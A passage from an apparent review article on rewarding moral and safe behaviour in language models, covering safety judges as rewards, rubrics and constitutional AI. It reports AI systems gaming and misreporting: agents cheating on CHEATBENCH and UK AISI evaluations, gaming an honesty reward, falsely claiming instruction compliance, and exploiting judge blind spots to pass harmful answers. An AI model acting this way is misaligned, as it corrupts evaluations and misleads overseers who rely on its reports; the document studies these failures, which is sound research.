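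The theorem assumes that no such generalisation is possible. Each outcome's value is independent of every other's, so an agent that learns it is bad to black out one city learns nothing about blacking out the next. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this and prove a second version, in which the agent generalises perfectly within groups of similar outcomes but not between them. They argue that p would stay about as small, because similar outcomes should be about equally attainable. This is plausible for narrow groups, but it seems wrong for a broad group such as "the lights stay on and nobody gets hurt", since a capable agent could nearly always reach some outcome in it.

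Other premises are also open to doubt:

- *The objective never changes.* Developers who keep correcting the proxy are outside the theorem, and Marklund and colleagues suggest this as a remedy.
- *The agent fully maximises the proxy.* Today's developers usually stop training early and then freeze the model. Marklund and colleagues leave open whether such a model could still behave like a maximiser.
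- *Only outcomes count.* The theorem does not cover objectives that score actions directly, as Delphi's verdicts and Dargasz's rules do.
- *What people value is independent of what is attainable.* People's values developed in the world they live in, so this is unlikely to be exactly true.

The theorem therefore gives no probability of catastrophe for the systems that companies now build, but this does not show that a powerful maximiser would be safe. Another result in the paper, closer to current practice, is that even a proxy with very little information can improve on random behaviour if the agent optimises it weakly enough. Gao and colleagues' curves show the same pattern, with a gain at first and a loss later.

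### Safety judges as rewards

In *Jev-as-a-Reward*, Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026) looked for this kind of failure in a score with moral content. They trained two small Llama and Qwen chat models on rewards from Jev, a commercial judge model that returns a probability instead of text. For harmful prompts, the reward was 1 minus the probability that the answer would help cause harm. For other prompts, it was 1 minus the probability that the answer was a refusal.

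Before training, Jev was compared with human labels. It passed 30 of 267 harmful answers as safe with at least 93% confidence, but it never flagged a safe answer as harmful with that much confidence. A policy could exploit such confident errors, because a system that sends only uncertain cases to a stronger judge would never send these.

During training, a separate judge model checked every answer without affecting the reward. Lee and colleagues tracked how much harm Jev confidently passed and what share of all remaining harm this was. The share can rise even as the amount falls. For example, if 100 of 1,000 answers are harmful before training and Jev confidently passes 10 of them, the share is 10%. If 10 are harmful after training and Jev confidently passes 5, the share has risen to 50%, but the amount has halved.

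In practice, the amount fell in all 11 runs that used Jev's probability as the reward, and the drop was statistically significant in seven. In the main Llama run, it fell from 1.48% to 0.54% of answers to harmful prompts. The share usually rose across the 11 runs, because training removed the harm that Jev could detect faster than the harm it couldn't.

Turning the same probability into a pass or a fail reversed the result. When answers below 0.5 earned 1 and all others earned 0, the amount of confidently passed harm rose by 1.5 and 1.7 percentage points in the two runs. Standard tests would have missed this, as the results for Llama show:

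| Reward | Successful attacks, HarmBench test | Win rate against the original model |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 28.7% | 50% |
| Probability | 4.0%, 15.3% | 23%, 34% |
| Pass or fail | 16.3%, 16.7% | 28%, 34% |
| Probability plus a helpfulness score | 1.7%, 3.3% | 59%, 53% |

Each pair of figures comes from two runs. Using a safety score alone made the answers less useful, based on the win rate another judge model assigned. Adding a helpfulness score corrected this for Llama but not for Qwen.

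Replacing Jev with WildGuard, an open judge, gave a more worrying result in one of two runs. Passed harm rose from 0.95% to 2.01%, as measured by one of the two checking models. Most of the answers responsible began with a refusal and then supplied what the user had asked for. The other checking model missed most of these answers, so detecting the failure depended on which model was used as the standard.

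The human labels were not a firm standard either. Two annotators labelled 200 answers from late in training. Of the answers that the main checking model had flagged and Jev had confidently passed, only 13.3% were harmful by the final human label. Ten confidently passed answers were harmful by that label, and GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 each caught at most one. But the annotators agreed only slightly better than chance, and they never both labelled any one of these answers harmful. Some of the blind spot may therefore be cases where people disagree.

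The results come from two small models and one main judge, so they don't establish that probabilities are safe rewards in general. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) found that reinforcement learning easily exploits judge models even on school-level maths problems, where the right answer is known, if the judges have had no special preparation for grading them. The policies needed only ordinary wrong solutions to do this.

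### Agents that game their graders

Agents can also game a reward for a virtue. In August 2026, the AI company Anthropic reported that it had rolled back a training run after its agents learned to game an honesty reward by adding excessive disclaimers. *CHEATBENCH* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cites this incident as one reason for building a benchmark that measures how often agents cheat when a task is hard and a shortcut is available.

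Most of its tasks have three parts: a reason to expect honest work, a clue that leads to a shortcut, and an action that counts as cheating. For example, an agent has to work out from a photograph where it was taken, and the image's metadata points to a file with the coordinates. Noticing the metadata is fine, but trying to read the file is cheating. In a protein-design task, Claude Opus 5 wrote that it shouldn't look at a colleague's designs, then opened them in its next command.

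Among nine current agents, Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest cheating score, averaging 11.2% over ten categories, and Grok 4.7 had the highest, at 77.9%. (One category measures how far an agent shifts its estimates towards the user's views, so the average is not strictly a rate.) Adding "Don't cheat!" or a similar reminder often reduced cheating but did not eliminate it. On matched tasks, the older GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro found fewer of the clues than three newer agents and cheated less often after finding one.

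These figures depend heavily on the setting. Muse Spark 1.3 cheated in 41.6% of cases with its maker's own agent software and in 96.6% with a general-purpose alternative. In a chess task, changing one sentence of the prompt made cheating much rarer. A low score shows only that an agent did not take the opportunities that Phan and colleagues planted. The benchmark tests agents after training, so it cannot show which rewards, if any, taught them to cheat.

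Cheating also occurs in tests that were not designed to elicit it. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in July 2026 that it found cheating in all its capability evaluations. Five models from OpenAI and Anthropic all tried to cheat on its cybersecurity tasks. The rate for GPT-5.4 was 14.1%, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. Cheating makes a model look more capable than it is, which makes the test less valid. Asking the model about its behaviour doesn't reliably correct the score. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that the models, when asked afterwards, described their behaviour as wrong less than half the time.

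## A model rewarded for arguing well about moral dilemmas

A model rewarded for its verdicts may reach the right verdict for bad reasons, like the classifier that approved of the broken promise because of the word "accident". De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, rewarded the arguments instead, expecting that a model that argues well about moral dilemmas would also judge them well. The small Google DeepMind model they trained became firmer and steadier in its verdicts, but its judgment did not improve.

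### Rewards for actions and for keywords

A simpler approach is to reward actions. In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) trained a Google model with 2 billion parameters to play the iterated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players repeatedly choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other player gets nothing. In the main experiments, the opponent played tit for tat, copying the model's last move.

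Besides the game's own points, Tennant and colleagues used two moral rewards:

- *Deontological*: −3 for defecting against an opponent who has just cooperated, and 0 otherwise.
- *Utilitarian*: the sum of both players' points.

The agent rewarded for its own points learned to defect. The deontological agent almost never broke its rule, and the utilitarian agent learned to cooperate. Anyone can read and dispute these rewards, which Tennant and colleagues consider an advantage over reward models trained on human comparisons.

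A readable reward doesn't guarantee that the agent learns the principle behind it, though. Tennant and colleagues also tested their agents on other games against an opponent that moved at random. In one, the players each get 4 points if they both defect, 1 if they both cooperate, and nothing if they choose differently. Defecting then produces an average total of 4 points and cooperating 1, so a utilitarian should defect. The utilitarian agent cooperated nearly every time. It had apparently learned to cooperate rather than to maximise the total, because cooperating maximises the total in the prisoner's dilemma.

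The choice of game seems to matter a great deal. *Pedagogical Games* trained a model with moral rewards on purely numerical games. Training on public goods games, in which the members of a group decide how much to pay into a common pot, reduced the model's harmful actions in unrelated settings by up to 35%. Training on two-player games of reciprocity had no such effect.

An and Du (2025), in *MoralReason*, added a reward for reasoning. They started with 680 two-option dilemmas on which human annotators had disagreed. Claude Sonnet 4 reasoned through every dilemma as a utilitarian, a deontologist and a virtue ethicist, and its choices became the labels. An and Du then trained a separate copy of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model for each theory. An answer earned 3 points for choosing the theory's option, lost 1 point for choosing the other and lost 3 for making no clear choice. It also earned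 0.3 points for each word it used from a list associated with the theory, up to 2 points.

Because of this maximum, a wrong choice with all the keywords earns 1 point, while a right choice with none earns 3, so keywords can't make up for a wrong choice. But they can raise a right choice from 3 points to 5, whether or not they form an argument.

An and Du used 119 dilemmas on which the three theories disagreed for training and 50 others for testing. The utilitarian score rose from 0.207 to 0.964 and the deontological score from 0.207 to 0.657. Training on virtue ethics did not raise its score above the original 0.586. A softmax function produces these scores by converting the shares of decisions that match each theory into three numbers that add up to 1, which can exaggerate the differences between the shares. With a softmax temperature of 0.1, for example, a model that matched the utilitarian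 labels in 80% of cases and each of the other two sets in 40% would score 0.96 for utilitarianism.

An and Du also reported each model's best score on the test dilemmas during training, which makes the results look better than they are. The deontological model peaked halfway through and then got worse. Since Claude wrote the labels, a high score means the model agreed with Claude's idea of what a utilitarian would do.

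### Dilemmas from novels

De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues wanted to reward whole arguments rather than a list of words. They first needed dilemmas with no easy way out, since a model could otherwise earn its reward by proposing a compromise. A larger model, Gemma-4 31B, extracted 185 candidates from *Les Misérables*, *Pride and Prejudice*, *Moby-Dick* and *Crime and Punishment*, with nearly half coming from *Les Misérables*. It also translated each one into logical formulas for the situation P and two duties, D₁ and D₂. A solver, which is a program that works out whether a set of formulas can all be true together, then checked three conditions:

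1. P and D₁ can be true together.
2. P and D₂ can be true together.
3. P, D₁ and D₂ cannot all be true together.

Suppose a man can feed a starving child only by stealing bread. One duty requires him to steal it and the other forbids it, so he can fulfil either duty but not both. Of the 185 candidates, 156 met all three conditions. (The extraction prompt uses the stolen bread as its worked example, but that version would fail the second condition. Its premise already includes the theft, which makes the duty not to steal impossible to fulfil.)

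The solver checks only the formulas, so a dilemma that the larger model translated badly may still pass. It also treats both duties as absolute. For Ross's broken promise, it would confirm that nobody can both keep the appointment and help the victims, but the formulas cannot express that helping matters more. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, which leaves only the judge to determine how a dilemma should be resolved.

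The researchers paired each dilemma with each of five ethical frameworks, giving 780 prompts. The frameworks were Kantian deontology, utilitarianism, virtue ethics, care ethics (which emphasises relationships and the needs of dependent people) and social contract theory (which bases morality on rules people would agree to live by). Each prompt told the model to resolve the dilemma strictly within the assigned framework, so answers were compared only with others written within the same framework.

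### Eight answers in a tournament

The policy was Gemma-4 4B, a much smaller model from the same family. It wrote eight answers to each prompt, and the same model, given a different prompt, then judged them in pairs. The judge prompt contains 15 questions about logic, rhetoric and dialectic (how well an argument helps to settle the issue, for example by answering likely objections). The judge picks a winner for each of these three aspects and an overall winner, but only the overall verdict affects the reward.

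Eight answers make 28 pairs. The judge compared each pair in both orders, making 56 judgments per prompt. If its preference changed with the order, the pair counted as a tie.

To turn these results into scores, De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues used the Rao–Kupper model, an extension of the Bradley–Terry model that allows ties:

P(i beats j) = e^(sᵢ) / (e^(sᵢ) + ν · e^(sⱼ)), with ν > 1

Here s is the strength of an answer, and a larger ν makes ties more likely. If two answers are equally strong and ν is 1.5, each wins with probability 0.4 and they tie with probability 0.2. An answer then loses 0.3 points for each standard deviation its length is above its group's average. The training step compares its final score with the average score of the other seven answers in the group.

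The model writes out some thinking before each answer, but the training step used only the answer. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues masked the thinking to keep the reward from shaping it, since people may want to read it to monitor the model.

### The judge and human raters

To check whether the judge's preferences were reasonable, De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues gave it 15,000 pairs of arguments that people had written and crowdworkers had rated for quality. For 66.5% of the pairs, it preferred the same argument regardless of the order in which the two were presented, and in 78.5% of those cases it chose the one people had rated higher. Its accuracy was 55.0% when the crowdworkers' ratings were close and 93.3% when they were far apart. The researchers conclude that the judge rates arguments as human annotators do.

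That is fair for the pairs on which the judge was consistent. If the other third count as misses, it reliably picked people's favourite only about 52% of the time. The 31B model was hardly more accurate when it was consistent (80.4%), but it left only 10.7% of pairs unresolved. It also agreed with three expert raters about as well as they agreed with one another. However, the 31B model was not used in the training, so its good results are weak evidence about the judge that was.

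### Steadier verdicts without better judgment

After training, the model was given three tests. MoralChoice, the source of An and Du's dilemmas, offers two options, and a verdict flips if the model changes its choice when the options swap places. ELEPHANT contains 1,391 posts from people who want everyday advice. It measures how often a model sides with the narrator of a conflict both before and after the two sides trade places, and how often it accepts the user's framing. For example, if a woman asks how to make her selfish brother pay for their father's care, a reply that accepts her framing explains how to make him pay without asking whether he is selfish or has no money. In MORABLES, the model picks the moral of a fable from five choices.

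De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues also tested the original model with four worked examples in its prompt and no extra training. They either chose the examples to discourage those faults or picked them at random.

| Measure | Original model | After training | Original with chosen examples | Original with random examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict flips, ambiguous dilemmas | 14.3% | 6.6% | 2.1% | 4.3% |
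| Siding with the narrator | 45.3% | 44.0% | 26.8% | 48.8% |
| Accepting the user's framing | 5.2% | 7.5% | 29.0% | 81.4% |
| Indirect advice | 25.5% | 6.2% | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| Right moral for a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% | – | – |

Training halved the flips and made the advice much more direct. But the model still sided with whoever told the story, accepted more of users' assumptions, and did slightly worse on the fables.

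*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) treats coherence as a precondition for aligning an agent. A verdict that depends on which option comes first can't be a considered moral judgment. But a model that always accepts the asker's account can give perfectly consistent verdicts when the options are swapped, because the swap doesn't change the story. A developer who checked only for this consistency would have concluded that the training had worked.

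The examples support the same point without any training. Even random examples reduced flips more than training did, while acceptance of the user's framing rose to 81.4%. Only the chosen examples substantially reduced siding with the narrator, but with them the model also called 32 of 587 clear-cut dilemmas irresolvable, compared with 5 without examples and 3 after training.

Some of these measurements are unreliable. The original and trained models scored their own answers for framing and directness. When the 31B model rescored the same answers, acceptance of the user's framing also rose, but from 54.3% to 58.6%. The levels in the two sets of scores differ by a factor of about eight or more, so the 7.5% means little by itself.

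The drop in scores on the fables was measured without a judge, and it is too large to be explained by the particular fables in the test. But finding a fable's moral depends partly on reading comprehension, and MORABLES accepts only one moral for each fable. The results are therefore better evidence that moral judgment failed to improve than that it got worse.

De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that a model rewarded for reaching a verdict will base it on the easiest premise available, which is usually the one in the user's message. This would explain why training and the examples each increased both directness and acceptance of the user's framing. The researchers have not tested whether the two increase at the same time during training.

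The new consistency didn't extend to the model's work as a judge, either. The policy and judge share weights, so training changed both. After training, the judge reversed its verdict on 38.5% of pairs of human-written arguments when their order changed, up from 29.9%.

### Where "must" and "should" came from

The model went through all the prompts twice, so De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues could compare its earlier and later answers to the same dilemma. They measured 101 features of style, and the clearest change was in the use of "must" and "should", which rose by about one standard deviation. Much of this rise came from longer answers, but 0.26 standard deviations remained after they adjusted for length. "Because", "though" and "even if" became rarer, and sentences became shorter and simpler. In an early answer the model explained why a person has dignity, but in a later one it wrote what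 "we must" do to resolve the question.

The shift hardly depended on the assigned framework. Use of "must" and "should" increased by 24% to 49% under all five. Kantian vocabulary declined in the Kantian answers, so the model had learned a way of talking rather than a moral theory.

To find out whether the judge was responsible, they compared the eight answers within each group, using a regression for each feature to see whether answers with more of it than the others earned a higher reward. "Must" and "should" had the strongest positive association with reward of any feature, at +0.12 per standard deviation. Half of the features that changed in every training run were significantly associated with the reward, and 82% of these had moved in the rewarded direction.

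This is fairly convincing evidence that the style comes from the judge, but a regression can't show that the word "must" itself raises the score. Answers with more "musts" may also commit to a clearer conclusion, which would be a reasonable basis for a higher score. A few features became more common even though the reward slightly discouraged them, including bullet points and phrases that echo the scholarly role the prompt gave the model.

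The regression also explains why the average answer grew from 780 to 1,078 words despite the length penalty. The judge gave longer answers higher scores, and the penalty cancelled that advantage within each group of eight. But the penalty compares an answer only with the other seven in its group, so it has no effect when all eight get longer.

Checking the judge on human-written arguments gave a misleading idea of what it would reward. On those arguments, its overall verdict agreed most often with its verdict on rhetoric, but on the policy's own answers, the overall verdict followed dialectic most closely and rhetoric least.

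### Without novels and without masking

Two further training runs each changed one part of the design. The first replaced the dilemmas from novels with ones a model had invented. The second applied the reward to the model's thinking as well as its answers. Both kept nearly all of the improvement in flips and sided with the narrator more often than the main run, by 4.6 and 3.7 percentage points respectively.

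The run with invented dilemmas produced most of the same style at almost full strength, so the model's use of "must" did not come from Victor Hugo. The style was weaker in the run without masking. Compared with the main model, that model did 2.1 points better on the fables, though still worse than the original, and accepted the user's framing 5.8 points more often.

As a side effect of masking, the thinking in the main run shrank from 392 to 265 words while the answers grew, and the two shared less wording. The reward never acted directly on the thinking, but the same weights produce both the thinking and the answers. If the two diverge, the thinking may reveal less about how the model reached its verdict.

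De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues trained one small model, and only once for each configuration. Their margins of error cover the choice of dilemmas and test items but not random variation between training runs, so a difference of a few points between two runs could be chance. The main pattern is more reliable because it appeared in all three runs. They also never trained against a fixed judge, so it is unclear whether the results come from rewarding arguments in general or from letting a model grade itself. No human rated the trained model's arguments. They decided not to release the trained models, which could supply confident language for whatever a user already believes.

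### Approval as a yardstick

Human ratings might not have settled whether the arguments were good. *A moral Turing test* (Garcia, Qian and Palminteri, 2026), a study with a co-author at Google DeepMind, collected answers to 60 scenarios from 30 people and two versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5. Each answer was a yes or no with a short justification. Another 230 people read a mixture of these answers, guessed whether a human or an AI had written each one, and said whether they agreed with it. Some of them read AI answers that had been rewritten.

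Readers of the unedited answers correctly guessed whether a human or an AI had written them 64% of the time for the older version of GPT-3.5 and 71% for the newer one. They agreed less with answers they believed an AI had written, whoever the real author was. Yet in the hardest dilemmas, such as whether to push someone off a bridge to save five others, they agreed more with the AI's answers than with people's. They seem to have believed that humans wrote the AI answers they liked.

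In the hardest dilemmas, the preference for AI answers was statistically significant only for the newer version, and the penalty for suspected AI authorship only for the older one. Both versions are long out of date. A more serious problem is that the readers guessed the source themselves, so they may have attributed an answer to an AI because they disagreed with it, rather than disagreed because they thought an AI had written it. Labelling the answers as human or AI at random would separate these two explanations.

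By contrast, in *Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024), people who did not know the source rated GPT-4's moral reasoning above that of humans on almost every dimension, including virtue and trustworthiness. A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, notes that the human answers came from undergraduates and attributes the AI's advantage to style. If that is right, people share the tournament judge's bias toward a certain kind of prose, and checking a judge against human ratings would not reveal it.

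Garcia and colleagues found mixed evidence on this. Length, typos and the use of "I" affected who readers thought had written an answer, but mostly did not predict whether they agreed with it. However, after GPT-3.5 rewrote the older version's answers to be shorter and simpler, with a few typos, readers no longer preferred the AI answers in the hardest dilemmas. GPT-3.5 was told to keep the meaning but stay under 120 characters, so it may have removed some of the reasons along with the polish.

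## Scores built from written criteria: constitutions and rubrics

In De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues' tournament, nobody could tell from the reward which of the judge's 15 questions had decided it. Developers can instead record a verdict on each written criterion and compute the score from those verdicts. This approach grew out of an earlier one, in which written principles guided the judge but the score did not show which principles had affected it.

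### Constitutional AI

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, wanted to train a harmless assistant without asking people to label harmful answers. The usual method took tens of thousands of labels, and they argued that nobody could summarise the combined effect of so many. They replaced the labels with a short list of principles, the "constitution", which anyone can read. Their method, developed at Anthropic, has four steps:

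1. A helpful model answers prompts that people wrote to provoke harmful answers. It criticises each answer by a principle and rewrites it, and the developers train it on the rewritten answers. When a user asks for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, for example, the first answer recommends an app and the rewritten one calls this an invasion of privacy.
2. The resulting model writes two answers to each harmful prompt. A second model reads them together with one of 16 principles, drawn at random, and estimates the probability that each answer is the better one by that principle.
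3. The developers mix these comparisons with human comparisons of helpfulness and train a reward model on the mixture.
4. They train the assistant by reinforcement learning against the reward model.

Until step 3, a developer can look up any comparison and find the principle behind it, but the reward model's scores can't be traced this way. If the model gives a new answer 1.7, that number reflects all 16 principles and the helpfulness raters' opinions at once, and nobody can separate them. People can learn from the constitution what the developers were aiming at, but not why the answer got 1.7.

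Crowdworkers found the assistant trained with a constitution less harmful than one trained on human labels for harm, at the same level of helpfulness. Bai and colleagues admit that they chose the principles "in a fairly ad hoc and iterative way", and recommend involving more people in writing them.

### Adding up the verdicts

A rubric keeps the criteria in the score. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, trace the idea to education, where teachers use rubrics to mark essays. In their survey, a rubric is a structured set of explicit criteria that a judge can check one at a time. The usual score is a weighted sum:

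S = Σ wᵢvᵢ / (sum of the positive weights)

Here vᵢ is 1 if the answer meets criterion i and 0 otherwise, and wᵢ is the criterion's weight, which is negative for behaviour to avoid. As with a vector of rewards, the result for each criterion stays visible, but training uses a single number.

Suppose a woman manages her father's bank account and asks an assistant how to take £300 from it for her rent without him noticing. Answer A kindly explains how to disguise the withdrawal as grocery shopping and adds the address of a charity that helps tenants. Answer B is "No, that would be stealing."

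| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does not help anyone steal or deceive | 5 | No | Yes |
| Offers a way to pay the rent | 3 | Yes | No |
| Mentions a source of outside help | 2 | Yes | No |
| Is kind | 2 | Yes | No |
| Total out of 12 | | 7 | 5 |

Answer A scores 0.58 and answer B scores 0.42, so training would push the policy towards A. Few people would defend that result, even though anyone can trace A's score to its verdicts and every verdict is correct.

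Raising the first weight to 8 puts B ahead by 8 to 7. But if somebody then adds the criterion "explains how to pay the money back", with a weight of 2, A could meet it and win by 9 to 8. So whether minor merits can outweigh a serious violation depends on how many of them the rubric lists.

A veto removes this dependence. If any answer that fails the first criterion scores 0, then A gets 0, B still gets 5, and a kind refusal that recommends the charity can get all 12. But the veto has drawbacks. An answer that helps the woman take £300 scores the same as one that helps her empty the account, so training on this score does not push the policy toward the lesser harm. A single mistaken verdict can also give a good answer a 0. Someone also has to decide which criteria should carry a veto. Lying to a violent man about where his wife is hiding would fail the first criterion, but Ross would have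 said that the duty not to lie is outweighed there.

### QA-LIGN: a constitution as 167 questions

Dineen, RRV and colleagues (2025), in *QA-LIGN*, combined a constitution with a partial veto. They had language models expand three principles (helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness) into 167 questions, edited these lightly, and kept them fixed throughout training. The questions belong to 40 dimensions. Forty-two of them are pass-or-fail "gates", and the others ask for a grade from A to F, which the system converts to a number between 1 and −1. It then combines the verdicts as follows:

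- A dimension scores −1 if the answer fails any of its gates, and otherwise gets its lowest grade.
- A principle gets the average of its dimensions.
- The answer gets whichever is lower, its harmlessness score or the average of all three principles.

An answer that scores 1 for helpfulness, 1 for honesty and −0.5 for harmlessness has an average of 0.5, but its reward is −0.5, so its helpfulness doesn't make up for the harm. However, harmlessness is itself an average, so high scores on some harmlessness dimensions can offset a failure in another. If ten harmlessness dimensions apply and an otherwise perfect answer fails a gate in one of them, its harmlessness score and its reward are both 0.8.

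The full reward has a more serious flaw. The policy writes a draft, reflects on it and writes a revision, and the judge scores both versions. If the revision is better, the reward is

R₁ + R₂ + 10 × (R₂ − R₁)

where R₁ is the draft's score and R₂ is the revision's. A perfect draft with a perfect revision earns 2. The worst possible draft, at −1, followed by a perfect revision earns 20. The formula therefore pays the policy to write something harmful first and then correct it. Dineen and colleagues did find that harmful drafts persisted. They put this down to the short training and expected longer training to fix it, which the formula gives good reason to doubt.

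QA-LIGN trained a version of Llama 3.1 8B that someone had modified to comply with harmful requests. On six safety tests, the trained model gave harmful answers 18.7% of the time, compared with 34.9% for a model trained directly on comparisons for the same number of steps. It also refused fewer harmless requests, 0.67% compared with 4.8%. But the tests did not assess the drafts, and each step of QA-LIGN takes far more computation, since it can require more than 13,000 calls to the judge. With eight times as many steps, the comparison-trained model did about as well as QA-LIGN on the six tests and better on a set of deliberate attacks.

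Dineen and colleagues argue that it would be hard for a policy to game 167 checks at once. But the same judge model performs every check, so a single weakness in that model could affect many of the results.

### Locked criteria and quoted evidence

A judge may also interpret the same criterion differently from one prompt to the next. Hong, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores*, try to prevent this with a system called RULERS, which has three stages:

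1. A language model turns a written rubric into a checklist, with rules for what counts as evidence. The system saves the checklist with a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single character, and uses the same checklist for every text.
2. The judge reads the text as numbered sentences, marks each item 0 (absent), 1 (partly present) or 2 (clearly present), and supplies exact quotations. A program checks that each quotation occurs in the sentence the judge cited.
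3. A statistical model, fitted to 200 texts that people have scored, converts the marks to the human scale.

On a set of student essays, GPT-4o-mini's agreement with human scores was 0.71 with RULERS and 0.46 when the model simply gave a score (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Applying the statistical conversion to the simple scores raised agreement to 0.54, so the conversion accounts for part of the gain. Removing either the locked checklist or the quotations lowered agreement to 0.68, a drop within the margin of error. These two features are therefore justified more by letting people check a score than by making it more accurate.

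Hong and colleagues did not test moral cases, where quotations would support some verdicts better than others. A judge could quote the sentence about groceries to show that answer A helps with deception, but no quotation can show that answer B doesn't. Under RULERS, the judge should report lower confidence or ask for human review when no short quotation can support a criterion. The program also can't check whether a genuine quotation supports the verdict. If the original rubric is vague or incomplete, the locked version will be too.

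### Judges that run programs

Some verdicts depend on facts that a judge can't reliably establish by reading. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (Liu and Wang, October 2026) describes a judge that can write and run short programs. One test prompt asks for college advice in which the letter p appears at least 15 times. Of the two answers compared, one had 16 and the other had 13. The judge counted with a program and preferred the correct answer in all six runs. A rival judge that had the same rule but could only read preferred the wrong answer every time.

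Such errors matter more when the verdicts are used as rewards. A policy trained on the rival judge's verdicts ended 56 of its 541 answers to an instruction-following test by explicitly claiming to have complied, compared with one for the original model. The share of prompts on which it obeyed every instruction fell from 72.1% to 63.4%. Policies trained with Liu and Wang's judge made such claims at most twice and followed instructions better than the original model.

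Their scoring formula also contains a kind of veto. A separate model reads only the user's request and writes two sorts of criteria: hard rules, which the judge marks 0 or 1, and principles, which it marks from 0 to 100. The score is

(number of hard rules met) + (average mark on the principles) / 101

The second part is always less than 1, so no amount of kindness can make up for a broken hard rule. If the ban on helping with theft were the only hard rule in the rent example, answer B would win. But every hard rule counts the same, so an answer that helps with theft while obeying a word limit and a formatting rule would score higher than an honest answer that breaks both of those rules.

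Liu and Wang also found that predictions can improve without the rubrics improving. They trained the rubric-writing model to favour the answers people prefer. Its average accuracy rose from 68.1% to 69.1%, but on instruction-following prompts, its rubrics' overlap with expert-written ones fell from 46.3 to 38.1 out of 100. The trained model dropped explicit requirements, such as writing entirely in Spanish, and added generic qualities such as accuracy.

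### Medical answers that scored higher and got worse

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tested what happens when a policy trains against a weighted sum of criteria. The researchers trained two Qwen3 models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, to answer medical questions. Each training question had a checklist of about 20 to 30 criteria, and a judge model marked each criterion as met or unmet.

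They then scored the models in two ways on HealthBench, a test of medical advice. *Coverage* is the score on detailed criteria written for each question, the same kind the models had trained on. *Appropriateness* is the score on criteria that physicians had agreed on and that were not used in training. These criteria cover whether the answer gets the important decision right for the user, for example by stating clearly that someone needs emergency care. A judge model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, graded both.

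For the smaller model, coverage rose by 5.5 points and appropriateness fell by 28.1. According to a second judge, from the same family as the one used in training, coverage rose by 17.7 points and appropriateness fell by 8.2. The direction of these changes is therefore better established than their size. Two judges that were given no rubric also preferred the original model's medical answers, one in 66% of the pairs it decided and the other in 94%.

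The trained model answered the prompt "My baby has a fever" with 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which requires that the advice to seek care not be buried in text. In a weighted sum, the points for a criterion don't depend on how hard it is to meet. Getting an emergency decision right takes clinical reasoning that a small model often lacks, while a reminder to drink water is easy to add. A policy can therefore get the decision wrong and make up the points with reminders.

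The researchers tested for this incentive before any training by editing 300 of the original model's answers. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9 points, about as much as paraphrasing changed it.

They also tried several changes to the training:

| Smaller model | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
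| Before rubric training | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum, tighter length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Weighted sum, critical criteria count triple | 32.0 | 25.3 |
| Same criteria, marked in groups | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Same criteria, one overall grade | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 |

Making the answers 42% shorter hardly helped, so length was not the main cause. Tripling the weight of the critical criteria, which is the first repair most people would try in the rent example, also hardly helped. A stronger penalty for drifting from the original model restored appropriateness only when it nearly stopped the model from learning.

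The researchers propose ProRubric as a fix. Before training, a language model sorts the checklist into two to five groups that match the stages of a medical consultation. An answer earns a group's points only if it meets every criterion in the group and avoids a stated failure, such as delaying urgent care. If a group contains one critical criterion and four easy ones, an answer that misses the critical one earns nothing for the easy ones, whereas a weighted sum would still give it points for them. With ProRubric, the answer about the baby shrank to 5,300 characters and met both of the physicians' criteria.

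The repair recovered 10.8 of the 28.1 points lost. The points for different groups still add up, so a policy can gain by adding material. Giving partial credit for each group worked about as well as the strict all-or-nothing rule, and so did asking the judge to read the whole checklist and return one grade from 1 to 10. The evidence therefore doesn't show that the strict rule caused the improvement. The single grade is the simplest repair, but it removes the separate verdicts that made the rubric traceable.

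The main results are clinical and come from single answers graded by judge models, though DeepSeek-V4-Pro agreed with physicians nearly as well as physicians agreed with one another. On a more general test of appropriateness, training on weighted sums also lowered scores in science and dialogue but raised them in writing. No model in the study was trained on a moral rubric. A rubric that rewards answers for "acknowledging the other person's feelings" might well have the same weakness, because a policy can acknowledge feelings in one sentence and still give terrible advice.

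### Adding criteria during training

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports that an earlier team had seen the same reversal and blamed rubrics that leave out important failures. Its results partly support that view. Adding one criterion, which requires the answer to stick to the question and suit the person asking, raised appropriateness under the weighted sum from 26.0 to 34.2. Adding it to ProRubric gave 43.1. The researchers don't count this criterion as part of their method, because it requires nearly the same thing as the physicians' criteria.

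Missing criteria are hard to predict, so *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) adds criteria to the rubric while the policy is training. For each question, a language model compares eight pairs of answers, each with one answer from the current policy and one from an earlier version. It lists differences that the rubric doesn't cover and turns them into about eight new weighted criteria. This can catch habits that appear only during training, such as opening with "The following advice is the most relevant", which can cause a judge to wrongly mark the answer as relevant.

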